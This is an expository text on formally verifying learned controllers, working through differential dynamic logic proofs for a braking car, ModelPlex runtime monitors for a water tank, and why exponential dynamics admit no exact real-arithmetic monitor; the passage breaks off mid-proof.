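# Limits of formal verification for learned controllers: solvable dynamics, real arithmetic and state-space enumeration

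## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. In a car, it might read the position and speed and then set the throttle or brakes. A learned controller is trained instead of written by hand, and is usually a neural network but sometimes a table of numbers. Verifying such a controller means proving that, in a mathematical model of the machine, it never brings the machine into an unsafe state such as a collision. The proof has to cover every starting state the model allows and everything that can happen from there. The methods come from verifying hand-written controllers, and a very simple car is enough to introduce them.

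### A car that must stop before a line

A hybrid system is a mathematical model in which discrete control decisions alternate with continuous motion described by differential equations. It can model a computer-controlled car, aircraft or robot, which moves continuously while its computer decides in steps. The physical part of the model, described by the differential equations, is called the plant.

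Suppose, for example, that a car is on a straight road with a line ahead of it at position m. The car has position x, velocity v and acceleration a, with x' = v and v' = a, where the prime means the rate of change over time. The controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. It makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, and the acceleration stays constant between decisions. The car must never cross the line.

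Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, writes this car as a hybrid program, that is, in a small programming language where a differential equation is a statement like any other. With B for the braking power and G for a condition still to be found, the program has two parts:

    ctrl   ≡  (?G; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)
    plant  ≡  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The sign := sets a variable to a value, and the semicolon means "and then". The sign ∪ means that either side may run. The test ?G lets a run continue only if G is true at that moment, so the car may accelerate only when G holds but may always brake. In the plant, the part after & is a region that the motion may not leave. Here it keeps the car from rolling backwards when it brakes and keeps the clock t from exceeding ε. The motion may also stop before t reaches ε, which covers a controller that reacts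 sooner than it has to. The whole system is `(ctrl; plant)*`, where the star means any number of rounds, including none.

The choice in ctrl is deliberately left open. This lets one proof cover many concrete controllers, as *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains. Any driver, human or artificial, who accelerates only when G holds and otherwise brakes is an instance of ctrl, and a neural network is just another way of making that choice. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a program of exactly this form to model a vehicle that follows waypoints under Autoware, a real driving software system.

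### The safety formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL for short, is a logic for statements about hybrid programs, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. Its standard safety statement is

    init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Read aloud: "If init is true now, then safe is true after every possible run of the controller and the plant, however many rounds they go through." The square brackets carry the word "every". Mitsch, in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, annotates the opening bracket of a similar car model with the comment "all runs of this hybrid program". Since the motion may stop at any moment, "after every run" amounts to "at every moment along the way". For the car, the formula becomes

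    v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2B(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ ε > 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] x ≤ m

A proof that assumes no specific numbers for the brakes or the reaction time holds for all cars of this kind, whatever their braking strength or controller speed.

A safety formula can be true even if the controller is useless. A car that never moves satisfies it, so dL has a second kind of bracket, ⟨ ⟩, meaning "some run", which can be used to prove that the car is also able to get somewhere. Worse, a modelling mistake can make the formula true for the wrong reason. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. If the modeller writes "the speed is at most the set speed" into the region that the motion may not leave, the model has no runs above the set speed, so the proof succeeds even for a faulty controller that always accelerates.

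### Why the car stays safe: loop invariants

The star allows any number of rounds, so nobody can prove the formula by going through the rounds one at a time. The way out is induction. A loop invariant is a condition J with three properties, which Quesel and colleagues set out as separate proof tasks:

- J is true at the start (init → J).
- If J is true before a round, it is true after it (J → [ctrl; plant] J).
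- J implies what we want (J → safe).

The obvious candidate, x ≤ m, fails at the second task. A car one metre before the line at 20 metres per second satisfies x ≤ m, and no controller can save it. The invariant has to leave room for braking. A car that brakes at rate B from velocity v needs v/B seconds to stop and covers v²/(2B) metres in that time. Its position plus this distance must not exceed m, and after rearranging, this is

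    v² ≤ 2B(m − x)

With brakes of 5 metres per second squared and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres.

The first task is trivial because init includes the condition. The third is also easy, because v² is never negative and B is positive, so m − x cannot be negative. The second task takes more work and splits into two cases, one for each choice the controller can make.

Suppose the car brakes for t seconds. Its velocity is then v − Bt and its position x + vt − Bt²/2. Put these into the two sides of the invariant:

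    left:    (v − Bt)²                    =  v² − 2Bvt + B²t²
    right:   2B(m − x − vt + Bt²/2)       =  2B(m − x) − 2Bvt + B²t²

Both sides have changed by the same amount, −2Bvt + B²t², so if the left side was no larger than the right before braking, it is still no larger after braking for any time t. Braking therefore preserves the invariant, and the car can still stop in time.

Acceleration is different, because the car gains speed and loses distance at once. The controller may not get another chance to act for ε seconds, so the invariant must still hold after ε seconds at full acceleration, when the velocity is v + Aε and the position x + vε + Aε²/2. Substituting these values gives the missing condition G:

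    2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2εv)

For the same car with A = 3, the condition requires 43.2 metres of free road instead of 40 if the reaction time is a tenth of a second, and 74.4 metres if it is a full second. Accelerating for less than ε seconds takes less room, so the condition covers that case as well. This completes the induction, which proves that the car never crosses the line.

Without such a condition, the proof fails. When Quesel and colleagues let the car accelerate at will, the prover produced a counterexample. The line is at position 0, and the car starts at −23 with a velocity of 986 and an acceleration of 38. A tenth of a time unit later, the car is at 75.79, far beyond the line. These values are unrealistic for a car, but the model allowed them.

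### Real arithmetic and Tarski's theorem

Once the programs are out of the way, what remains of a dL proof is a set of statements about real numbers. In the braking case, the claim that the car never crosses the line however long it brakes turns into

    ∀t ≥ 0:  x + vt − (B/2)t² ≤ m

where ∀ means "for all". This is a formula of first-order real arithmetic, the language that consists of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, joined by "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A computer cannot check such a formula by trying out all values of t. It needs an equivalent formula in which t no longer occurs.

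School algebra contains a famous case. Does the equation py² + qy + r = 0 have a real solution y? If p is not zero, the answer depends on the discriminant:

    ∃y: py² + qy + r = 0   ⟺   (p ≠ 0 ∧ q² − 4pr ≥ 0)  ∨  (p = 0 ∧ (q ≠ 0 ∨ r = 0))

The left side is a question about infinitely many candidates for y (∃ means "there exists"), while the right side is a few comparisons between the coefficients. Going from left to right is called quantifier elimination. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that this is always possible in real arithmetic, by an algorithm that accepts any formula of the language and outputs an equivalent one without quantifiers (*Intersection graphs of segments and ∃ℝ*, 2014). If the formula has no free variables, the answer is "true" or "false". Real arithmetic is therefore decidable, although the known procedures need a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case.

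The discriminant also explains where the car's invariant comes from. The braking formula requires that the quadratic −(B/2)t² + vt + (x − m) never rise above zero. This is a downward-opening parabola with its peak at t = v/B, and it stays at or below zero exactly when its discriminant, v² − 2B(m − x), is not positive, which is the invariant. Platzer uses elimination to discover conditions in this way, starting with the naive claim that a braking car is safe, eliminating the time, and reading off the missing condition. A car with v ≥ 0 that brakes at rate B stays behind the line if and only if v² ≤ 2B(m − x), so no larger set of starting states would be safe.

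The set of points that make a formula of real arithmetic true is called a semialgebraic set. *Lecture notes on complexity of quantifier elimination over the reals* (2021) states that, by Tarski's theorem, any such set is a union of solution sets of systems of polynomial inequalities. For fixed B and m, the car's safe states form a semialgebraic set in the plane of positions and velocities: half of a parabola lying on its side, with its tip at the line and at speed zero. Eliminating "there exists" projects a set onto fewer dimensions, and the projection of a semialgebraic set is also semialgebraic. *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020) gives the example that ∃y: xy > 0 is equivalent to x ≠ 0. The points (x, y) with xy > 0 fill two opposite quarters of the plane, and their projection onto the x-axis is everything except zero.

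### What training produces, and why tests do not settle it

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning. The algorithm repeatedly tries an action, observes the new state and receives a numerical reward, gradually shifting towards actions that bring more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Q-learning is the simplest version that Fulton and Platzer describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. It derives the policy from a table that estimates future reward for every pair of state and action. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table.

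A car trained with a reward for progress and a penalty for crossing the line might well learn to brake in time. But this training does not guarantee that the car will always satisfy v² ≤ 2B(m − x), especially in states it rarely encountered.

Platzer points out that a single bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but no finite set of successful runs can show that it is safe, because most such systems have infinitely many states and the tests miss almost all of them. A million test drives of the car check only a million of the uncountably many starting points in the plane. An engineer might extend the results to untested points by assuming that neighbouring states behave alike. This assumption is often reasonable for a simple braking rule, but for a neural network it needs its own proof.

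A more modest aim would be to show statistically that accidents are rare. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider even this completely infeasible by testing alone for today's self-driving cars. They also object to leaving unlikely disturbances out of a safety analysis. An event with a probability of 5% will still happen at some point on a long drive, and over a hundred independent occasions it has a more than 99% chance of happening at least once. A safety proof therefore covers every disturbance the model allows, however unlikely.

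Testing is still needed to find out whether the model resembles the machine, because no proof can establish that. Platzer (2019) remarks in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming a verified file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx makes no actual car any safer.

### Two routes to a guarantee

One way to get a guarantee for a learned controller is to check its actions while the machine runs instead of verifying the controller itself. The theorem about the car covers every controller that obeys ctrl, so each proposed action only has to be checked against ctrl before the car carries it out. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with 42 metres to go and the network proposes accelerating, the check computes that the car would need 43.2 metres, and the car brakes instead. In Fulton and Platzer's method, the proof establishes which actions are safe, but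 usually not which is best, and the learning algorithm optimizes among the safe ones. A component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions is often called a shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies dL proofs to a harder braking problem, in which the braking distance depends on an upper bound for a function of the vehicle's position. The proof must show that this bound remains valid while the vehicle brakes.

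The filter needs a safe action to fall back on in every reachable state, and here that action is braking. The filter does not improve the controller itself. If the network always outputs full acceleration, the filtered car is safe but very unpleasant to ride in.

The alternative is to prove something about the network itself. In the car model, this means replacing the open choice in ctrl with the function that the network computes, then proving the safety formula for that one controller. Writing out a learned policy case by case is rarely practical. For the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, Platzer estimates that it would have produced a hybrid program with about half a trillion cases. Specialized tools such as Verisig and POLAR instead analyse the network and the plant together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) extends this work from verifying controllers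 to repairing them. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) bring such proofs into general-purpose theorem provers, where a person guides the proof and the computer checks it. As long as the model is right, a controller proved safe in this way needs no filter to overrule it. But the proof applies only to that particular network, so the verification has to be run again after retraining.

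### Three limits

Both routes meet limits that better engineering alone will not remove. Checking an action against ctrl takes a few comparisons, but checking at runtime whether the car also moves as the plant predicts requires a formula for the motion. The car's solutions are polynomials, which real arithmetic can express, but many other machines follow equations whose solutions involve exponentials or sines, or have no closed form. Exact monitors are restricted to solvable dynamics only under some conditions, though the restriction is often assumed to be general. A program that tried to visit every state would also face astronomically many of them, even after rounding the real numbers to a grid. Finally, the general problem is undecidable. Fulton and Platzer note that for arbitrary control programs or differential equations, no algorithm can settle every safety formula of the kind above,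 so people have to find the proofs with whatever help automation can give.

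## How is a runtime monitor derived from a safety proof?

A safety proof about a model applies to a real machine only as long as the machine behaves like the model. A runtime monitor checks this by comparing measurements with the model while the machine runs. Choosing the comparison by hand is error-prone. ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, derives it by proof, so the monitor has its own guarantee. Mitsch and Platzer introduced the method in *ModelPlex* (2014), and their longer article of the same title (2016) proves its theorems and automates the derivation.

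### A tank that must not overflow

The running example in both papers is a water tank. It contains x litres and has room for m. At least every ε seconds a controller picks a flow f in litres per second, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. One round of the model, α, consists of ctrl followed by plant:

    ctrl   ≡  f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
    plant  ≡  t := 0; {x' = f, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

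The assignment f := ∗ gives f an arbitrary real value, and the test then discards runs in which this value is out of range. The controller may therefore drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε. At that maximum inflow, the tank takes exactly ε seconds to fill, and by then the controller has chosen a new flow. If a 10-litre tank contains 7 litres and the controller chooses a new flow every 2 seconds, the largest allowed inflow is 1.5 litres per second.

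The safety formula is

    0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [α*] 0 ≤ x ≤ m

KeYmaera X can prove it, and the loop invariant is simply 0 ≤ x ≤ m, the safety condition itself.

### Why an alarm on the invariant comes too late

The simplest monitor would sound an alarm when the safety condition fails, but by then the tank has already overflowed. Monitoring the loop invariant could give an earlier warning, because an invariant usually leaves some margin before an accident. The tank's invariant is the same as its safety condition, however, so it leaves no margin. The invariant for the car from the previous section leaves some, but this margin does not help.

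The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 42 metres before the line, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so the invariant v² ≤ 2B(m − x) holds. It then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. Its speed is now 20.3 metres per second, and it needs 41.2 metres to stop but has just under 40 left. The alarm sounds because the invariant is false, but full braking can no longer keep the car behind the line. A useful alarm has to sound while the invariant still holds, so it has to react to the decision to accelerate, not the resulting state.

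Checking only the invariant also misses faults where the system departs from the model without violating the invariant. If the tank's level drops from 7 litres to 6 while the inflow is open, the invariant holds before and after. But the model doesn't allow the drop, so the safety proof no longer applies to this tank. Mitsch and Platzer therefore check whether the model has a run from each measurement to the next.

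### A perfect monitor that is no use at runtime

In dL, this check is a single formula:

    ⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The values at the earlier measurement are x, f and t, and those at the later one are x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺. The formula means that some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one. For a general model, the shorthand is ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺), where x stands for all the variables that the model changes. A lemma in the 2016 article shows that, as long as all other variables keep their values, the formula is true for exactly those pairs of states that the model connects, which makes it a perfect monitor.

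To check whether the formula holds for two given measurements, a program would have to search over the number of rounds, the flow chosen in each round and the duration of each round, and solve the differential equation along the way. This would take too long for a controller that has to act within a fraction of a second.

Any condition that implies this formula is also a correct monitor, because it accepts only transitions that the model allows. ModelPlex looks for such a condition that consists of plain arithmetic comparisons. It does this before the machine is switched on, while x and x⁺ are still symbols, so only the numbers have to be filled in later.

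To find the condition, the prover tries to prove the perfect monitor. This attempt must fail because, for most pairs of states, no run leads from one to the other. But the prover breaks the program down into simpler pieces until only statements of real arithmetic remain. These statements, which are true for some measurements and false for others, form the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the process in the same way, with a proof that cannot be completed offline and is finished at runtime using concrete measurements.

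### The derivation, step by step

Write obs for the condition x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺. The starting point is ⟨α*⟩ obs.

**Unroll the loop once.** If a single round leads to the new state, then so does "any number of rounds". It is therefore enough to establish

    ⟨f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); plant⟩ obs

**Handle the choice of flow and the test.** Some run of f := ∗ succeeds if some value of f does, so the assignment turns into "there exists". A test lets a run through only if its condition is true, so it turns into "and":

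    ∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  ⟨plant⟩ obs )

**Replace the differential equation by its solution.** At constant flow f, the level after s seconds is x + fs, and the stopwatch, which starts at zero, shows s. The plant reaches the new state if it can run for some duration T that produces the measured values, without leaving its permitted region at any moment in between:

    ∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧
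         ∃T ≥ 0 ( ∀s (0 ≤ s ≤ T → x + fs ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε)
                  ∧ x + fT = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺ ) )

No program is left at this point. The formula belongs to first-order real arithmetic, because x + fs is a polynomial.

**Eliminate the quantifiers.** The two "there exists" are easy, since the formula itself contains the equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺. Insert f⁺ for f and t⁺ for T, and both quantifiers disappear. The remaining "for all" covers every moment s of the motion. But the level changes along a straight line, which is lowest at one of its ends, so it stays at or above zero if it is there at the beginning and at the end. Likewise, the stopwatch stays within ε if its last value does. The result is

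    −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

This is the finished model monitor, which checks at runtime that the verified model, including its physics, allows an observed change of state. The first part comes from the controller, the equation from the physics, and the rest from the region in which the differential equation applies.

Someone writing these conditions just by looking at the program could easily get them wrong. Mitsch and Platzer give two likely mistakes. One is to infer the condition t⁺ = 0 from the statement t := 0, which is false because the stopwatch keeps running after the reset. The other is to check the level at only one end of the motion instead of both.

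### Accepting and rejecting measurements

The tank again has room for 10 litres, with 2 seconds between decisions. At the first measurement it contains 7 litres. The controller sets the flow to 1, and 2 seconds later the sensor shows 9 litres. The monitor accepts this step because the flow is below the limit of 1.5, the measured level equals 7 + 1 · 2, and the elapsed time does not exceed 2 seconds.

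If the sensor instead shows 9.1 litres after the same command, the monitor rejects the transition, even though the tank is still far from overflowing and the invariant holds. The model predicts 9 litres, so water is getting in that it does not account for. The monitor would also reject a flow of 2 that raises the level from 7 to 9 litres in one second. In that case the level changes as the model predicts, but the controller exceeded its flow limit.

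The duration does not have to be among the measurements. Platzer gives a monitor for a bouncing ball with height x and velocity v, whose model has gravity g, no stopwatch and no damping:

    2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  (x⁺ > 0 ∧ v⁺ ≤ v  ∨  x⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ −v)

Here the elimination has to solve for T. The velocity before a bounce is v − gT, which determines T, and substituting this T into the formula for the height gives the first equation, the conservation of energy. With g rounded to 10, a ball that starts at rest from 5 metres has to leave the floor at 10 metres per second. A real ball might leave it at 8. The left side of the equation is then −100 and the right side −64, so the monitor rejects the transition. Platzer concludes that the model's assumption of a loss-free bounce is unrealistic.

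### The model monitor theorem

Theorem 1 of the 2016 article shows that checking pairs of consecutive states is enough to keep a whole run safe. Let φ be the initial condition and ψ the safety condition, and suppose φ → [α*]ψ has been proved. If the machine starts in a state that satisfies φ, and the monitor accepts each pair of consecutive measured states up to the nth, then the nth state satisfies ψ.

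The proof is a short induction, which shows that the model has a run from the first state to the nth:

- For n = 0, the run with no rounds at all leads from the first state to itself.
- Suppose the model has a run from the first state to the nth. The monitor accepted the next pair, so the model also has a run from the nth state to the next one. One run after the other is again a run of α*, because the star allows any number of rounds.

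The model can therefore reach the nth state from a permitted starting state, and the safety proof covers every state reachable in this way. The same argument works with the loop invariant in place of ψ.

Theorem 1 assumes that quantities outside the model's control stay constant. This is unrealistic for quantities such as the temperature of the water, so a corollary lifts the assumption for any quantity that does not appear in the model, the monitor or the safety condition. Another corollary allows the monitor to also check that constants such as ε have not changed.

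The guarantee covers only the measured states. Nothing records the level between measurements, so if there is no limit on how far the real flow can differ from the model, the tank may overflow before the next measurement. A third kind of check, the prediction monitor, addresses this by assuming a bound on the deviation. A model monitor also rejects a deviation only after it has happened, though it does so as soon as the measurements reveal it.

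### Checking the decision before the physics

For the controller's part of the model, the check can come earlier. A controller monitor compares the state before a decision with the state right after it, before the command reaches the valve or the brakes. The formula is

    ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ H)

where H is the region in which the plant must stay. For this purpose the reset of the stopwatch counts as part of ctrl, so that the plant is nothing but the differential equation.

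The derivation skips the differential equation altogether. This is legitimate because the motion may last for zero seconds: if H is true, the state after the decision is also the state after a whole round with a motion of no duration. For the tank, the monitor is

    −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  x ≥ 0

A controller monitor doesn't contain a solution of the system's differential equations, so the equations don't have to be solvable. Mitsch and Platzer built one for a ground robot whose equations they list as non-solvable.

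The car's controller has a choice, (?G; a := A) ∪ (a := −B). Some run of a choice succeeds if one of its sides does, so the sign ∪ turns into "or". Apart from the stopwatch, the controller monitor for the car is

    (G ∧ a⁺ = A  ∨  a⁺ = −B)  ∧  v ≥ 0

This monitor is the filter that the previous section used informally for a learned controller. In its exact form, it rejects a neural network's command to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared instead of 5, even on an empty road, because the verified controller allows only full acceleration and full braking. Allowing gentle braking requires a model with a := ∗ and a suitable test, as in the tank example, and a proof that this model is safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex for a neural controller that must keep a car at a positive position.

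By Theorem 2, if the current state satisfies the loop invariant and the controller monitor accepts a decision, then ctrl allows that decision, the invariant still holds, and the plant has a run from the resulting state. Every motion from that state that follows the model also preserves the invariant. The controller monitor cannot establish that the invariant held before the decision or that the motion follows the model. The model monitor checks both.

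Requiring only that the plant has some run is a weak condition, because a run of zero seconds counts. For example, the controller monitor accepts a decision to drain at 1 litre per second even when the tank is empty (x = 0), although in the model the level would become negative as soon as any time passed. If the real tank stays empty for a second, the model monitor computes a level of −1, compares it with the measured 0 and rejects the transition.

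Mitsch and Platzer ran both monitors in a simulation of the tank, with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that acts every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor detected this before the command took effect, and a fail-safe action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the water rose faster than commanded, by 1/20 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the command was fine. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the deviation was still small enough for the fail-safe action to keep the level safe. Without the controller monitor, the model monitor would have detected the bad command at 4 seconds, but one cycle later.

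### Exact and conservative monitors

An exact monitor accepts every transition the model allows and no others. A conservative monitor accepts only some of these transitions, so it is still safe, but it also raises false alarms that trigger the fallback unnecessarily. The definitions in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) require only that if the monitor returns "true", the model allows the transition.

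A monitor is exact if every proof step used to derive it replaces a formula with an equivalent one. Some steps use a stronger formula instead, so the monitor accepts fewer transitions.

| Step | New formula | What the monitor may reject although the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, choice, assignment, test | equivalent | nothing |
| Differential equation replaced by its solution | equivalent | nothing |
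| Quantifier elimination | equivalent | nothing |
| Loop replaced by one round | stronger | transitions that take several rounds |
| Differential equation skipped | stronger | transitions in which time passes |
| Fluctuating disturbance replaced by a constant one | stronger | some effects of fluctuation |
| Extra demand on the next cycle (prediction monitors) | stronger | decisions that a disturbance could make unsafe |
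| Interval arithmetic in place of real numbers | stronger | transitions close to a limit |

In the tank's derivation, only unrolling the loop makes the monitor inexact. Suppose the tank fills from 7 to 9 litres in one round and drains to 8 in the first second of the next, and the sensor misses the measurement in between. The perfect monitor accepts the transition from 7 to 8 because two rounds can produce it. The arithmetic monitor computes 7 − 1 · 1 = 6 and rejects it. For a single round, the arithmetic monitor is exact, which is enough for a machine that takes a measurement in every round. In 2014, Mitsch and Platzer stated the monitor for one round from the start, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) also reduces the analysis to the loop body.

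The loss from disturbances is more subtle. Real pipes and motors do not follow commands exactly, so a model may allow the rate of change to fluctuate within bounds. To obtain a solvable equation, the derivation treats the disturbance as constant. This loses nothing for the level of a tank, which depends only on the total amount of water. For a vehicle, it can exclude states that a varying disturbance could reach. Suppose a disturbance accelerates a cart from rest at 1 metre per second squared for one second, then slows it at the same rate for another. The cart is at rest again, but 1 metre further on. No constant disturbance can do this, because only a disturbance of zero leaves the cart at rest, and then the cart does not move.

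The last row of the table concerns the computer. Real arithmetic assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers round them, and rounding errors could make a monitor accept something it should reject. Mitsch and Platzer therefore represent each number by an interval certain to contain it, and accept x ≤ m only if the upper end of x's interval is no higher than the lower end of m's. VeriPhy, a later toolchain that Platzer describes, compiles the monitors to machine code with a chain of proofs down to the processor's instructions.

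An equation fares badly under this treatment. Intervals can confirm x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ only if both sides shrink to the same single number, which real measurements will hardly ever deliver. A monitor can thus be exact on paper and, on a real tank, reject nearly everything. The fault lies with the model, which leaves no room for imprecision, and the remedy is to put the imprecision into the model and prove safety again. If the true rate may differ from f by up to δ, the equation turns into a tolerance:

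    −δt⁺  ≤  x⁺ − (x + f⁺t⁺)  ≤  δt⁺

With δ = 0.1, the reading of 9.1 litres from the earlier example is acceptable, because it is off by 0.1 litres and the tolerance after 2 seconds is 0.2 litres. But the controller's limit drops from (m − x)/ε to (m − x)/ε − δ, here from 1.5 to 1.4 litres per second.

Mitsch and Platzer work out a harder version, in which the level sensor is off by up to u, the flow can be d times as strong as commanded, and the clock is slow by a fraction c. The inflow limit at a measured level x_s is then (m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε). For a sensor error of 0.2 litres, a flow up to 10% too strong and a clock up to 5% slow, the limit at a measured 7 litres is about 1.2 litres per second.

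### When the derivation always works

Two theorems in the 2016 article show that an algorithm can carry out this derivation without help for a class of models, not just for this tank. Both theorems assume that each round consists of a controller followed by a plant, with no loops inside either, and that the plant's differential equations are solvable. For prediction monitors, they also assume that the disturbance is constant and additive, meaning that the actual rate lies within a fixed distance δ of the modelled one.

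By Theorem 4, the correctness of a monitor is then decidable. If a candidate condition F is written in first-order real arithmetic, as the invariant and the plant's region are, an algorithm can determine whether F implies the formula it is meant to replace. That formula reduces to real arithmetic because there are no inner loops that would need invariants, and the differential equation can be replaced by its solution. Tarski's procedure can then decide whether the implication holds.

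By Theorem 5, an algorithm can also produce the monitor. The article first derives this from Theorem 4, using a procedure that lists all possible formulas and tests each until one passes. Taken literally, this procedure is useless because the formula "false" implies everything, so it passes the test and yields a monitor that rejects every transition.

The second proof is constructive and follows the derivation above. If the algorithm got stuck before reaching a quantifier-free arithmetic formula, the remaining formula would contain a loop, a differential equation or a quantifier. But the assumptions exclude loops, the solution replaces any differential equation, and quantifier elimination removes any quantifier, so the algorithm cannot get stuck this way.

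Both theorems state solvability as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The 2014 prototype found model monitors only for equations with polynomial solutions or for inequalities it could reduce to such equations. In both papers, Mitsch and Platzer leave model monitors for other equations to future work.

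## When does an exact monitor for the physics exist?

The ModelPlex theorems show that solvable equations are enough for a model monitor, but not that they are necessary. Whether they are necessary for an exact monitor depends mainly on whether the elapsed time is among the measurements. If it is, equations without a solution in real arithmetic have no exact monitor, provided that "solution" is understood broadly enough. Without that measurement, some equations have exact monitors even though their solutions contain exponentials or sines.

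### With a clock, the monitor describes the flow

Take a single round and look at the plant alone. It has a differential equation for the state x and a stopwatch t, which the controller has just reset. The flow φ(x, t) is the state that the plant reaches from x after t seconds. For the water tank, with inflow f, it is x + ft. From a given starting state the equation has only one solution, so the plant allows exactly the transitions with

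    x⁺ = φ(x, t⁺)  ∧  t⁺ ≥ 0

These triples of start, duration and end form the graph of the flow. An exact monitor is true for the triples on the graph and false for all others. If the monitor is a quantifier-free formula of real arithmetic, the graph is semialgebraic by definition. Conversely, if the graph is semialgebraic, some formula of real arithmetic describes it, and removing any quantifiers with Tarski's procedure gives an exact monitor. A model with a clock therefore has an exact monitor in real arithmetic if and only if its flow is semialgebraic.

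The other parts of a model rarely change this. The plant's region H adds the condition that φ(x, s) lies in H for every s between 0 and t⁺, which real arithmetic can express if it can express φ and H. A time limit ε does not help, because if a formula described the flow for the first ε seconds, two copies of it joined by "there exists an intermediate state" would describe the flow for 2ε seconds. The controller matters only in degenerate cases, for example if it lets the plant run only from states in which nothing moves.

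### Linear equations with polynomial solutions

Which flows are semialgebraic? Linear equations are the natural place to start. They have the form x' = Ax, where x is now a list of variables and A a square matrix of numbers. The flow is e^(At)x, and the matrix exponential is an infinite sum:

    e^(At)  =  I + At + A²t²/2 + A³t³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix. For the car at constant acceleration, the variables are position, velocity and acceleration, and the acceleration has rate of change zero. The powers of the matrix soon vanish:

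         0 1 0            0 0 1            0 0 0
    A =  0 0 1      A² =  0 0 0      A³ =  0 0 0
         0 0 0            0 0 0            0 0 0

The sum therefore stops after the third term:

                1  t  t²/2
    e^(At)  =   0  1  t
                0  0  1

Multiplying the first row by the state gives the position x + vt + at²/2, and the second row gives the velocity v + at. The earlier proofs about the car used these formulas.

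A matrix is nilpotent if some power of it is zero. For every such matrix A, the series for e^(At) has finitely many nonzero terms, so the flow is a polynomial in t. Conversely, suppose the entries of e^(At) are polynomials of degree less than N. Then the Nth derivative of e^(At), which is A^N e^(At), is zero for all t. At t = 0 this derivative equals A^N, so A^N = 0.

The simplest equation that fails is x' = −kx with k > 0. It describes an object cooling towards the temperature of the room, or the speed of a coasting car whose drag is proportional to its speed. The matrix is the single number −k, no power of which is zero, and the sum goes on forever:

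    1 − kt + k²t²/2 − k³t³/6 + …  =  e^(−kt)

Nilpotent systems are essentially chains of integrators. Acceleration feeds velocity, velocity feeds position, and in suitable coordinates no variable feeds back into itself. Friction, springs and heat loss introduce such feedback. The car has a polynomial solution only because its controller holds the acceleration constant between decisions. If a cruise control continuously adjusts the acceleration in proportion to the speed error, the speed follows v' = −k(v − v_set), and the solution is an exponential again.

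### Why exponentials and sines fail even on a short interval

A flow that is not a polynomial can still be semialgebraic. For example, y = 1/(1 − t) can be rewritten as the polynomial equation y(1 − t) = 1. Exponentials and sines cannot be rewritten this way, and the proof needs only elementary algebra.

Suppose a formula of real arithmetic describes the graph of a function f on some interval. The formula contains finitely many polynomials in t and y, and we can ignore any that are zero everywhere. Pick a point on the graph. If none of the polynomials were zero there, they would all keep their signs nearby, so the formula would be true in a whole disc around the point. A graph contains no disc, because it has only one y for each t. At every point of the graph, at least one of the polynomials is therefore zero, and so is their product. Sorted by powers of y, this product gives an equation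 that holds throughout the interval:

    p₀(t) + p₁(t)·f(t) + … + pₙ(t)·f(t)ⁿ  =  0

If f is an exponential or a sine, the left side is a power series that converges for every t. Such a function is zero everywhere if it is zero on any interval, so an equation that holds for a tenth of a second holds for all t. Shortening the monitored period from an hour to a tenth of a second therefore doesn't make a monitor easier to find.

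Now let f(t) = e^(−kt). As t grows, e^(−kt) shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so every term except p₀ tends to zero. Then p₀ must also tend to zero, and the only polynomial that does so is the zero polynomial. Dividing the equation by e^(−kt) and repeating the argument shows that p₁ is zero, then p₂, and so on for every pᵢ. This contradicts the fact that the product was not the zero polynomial.

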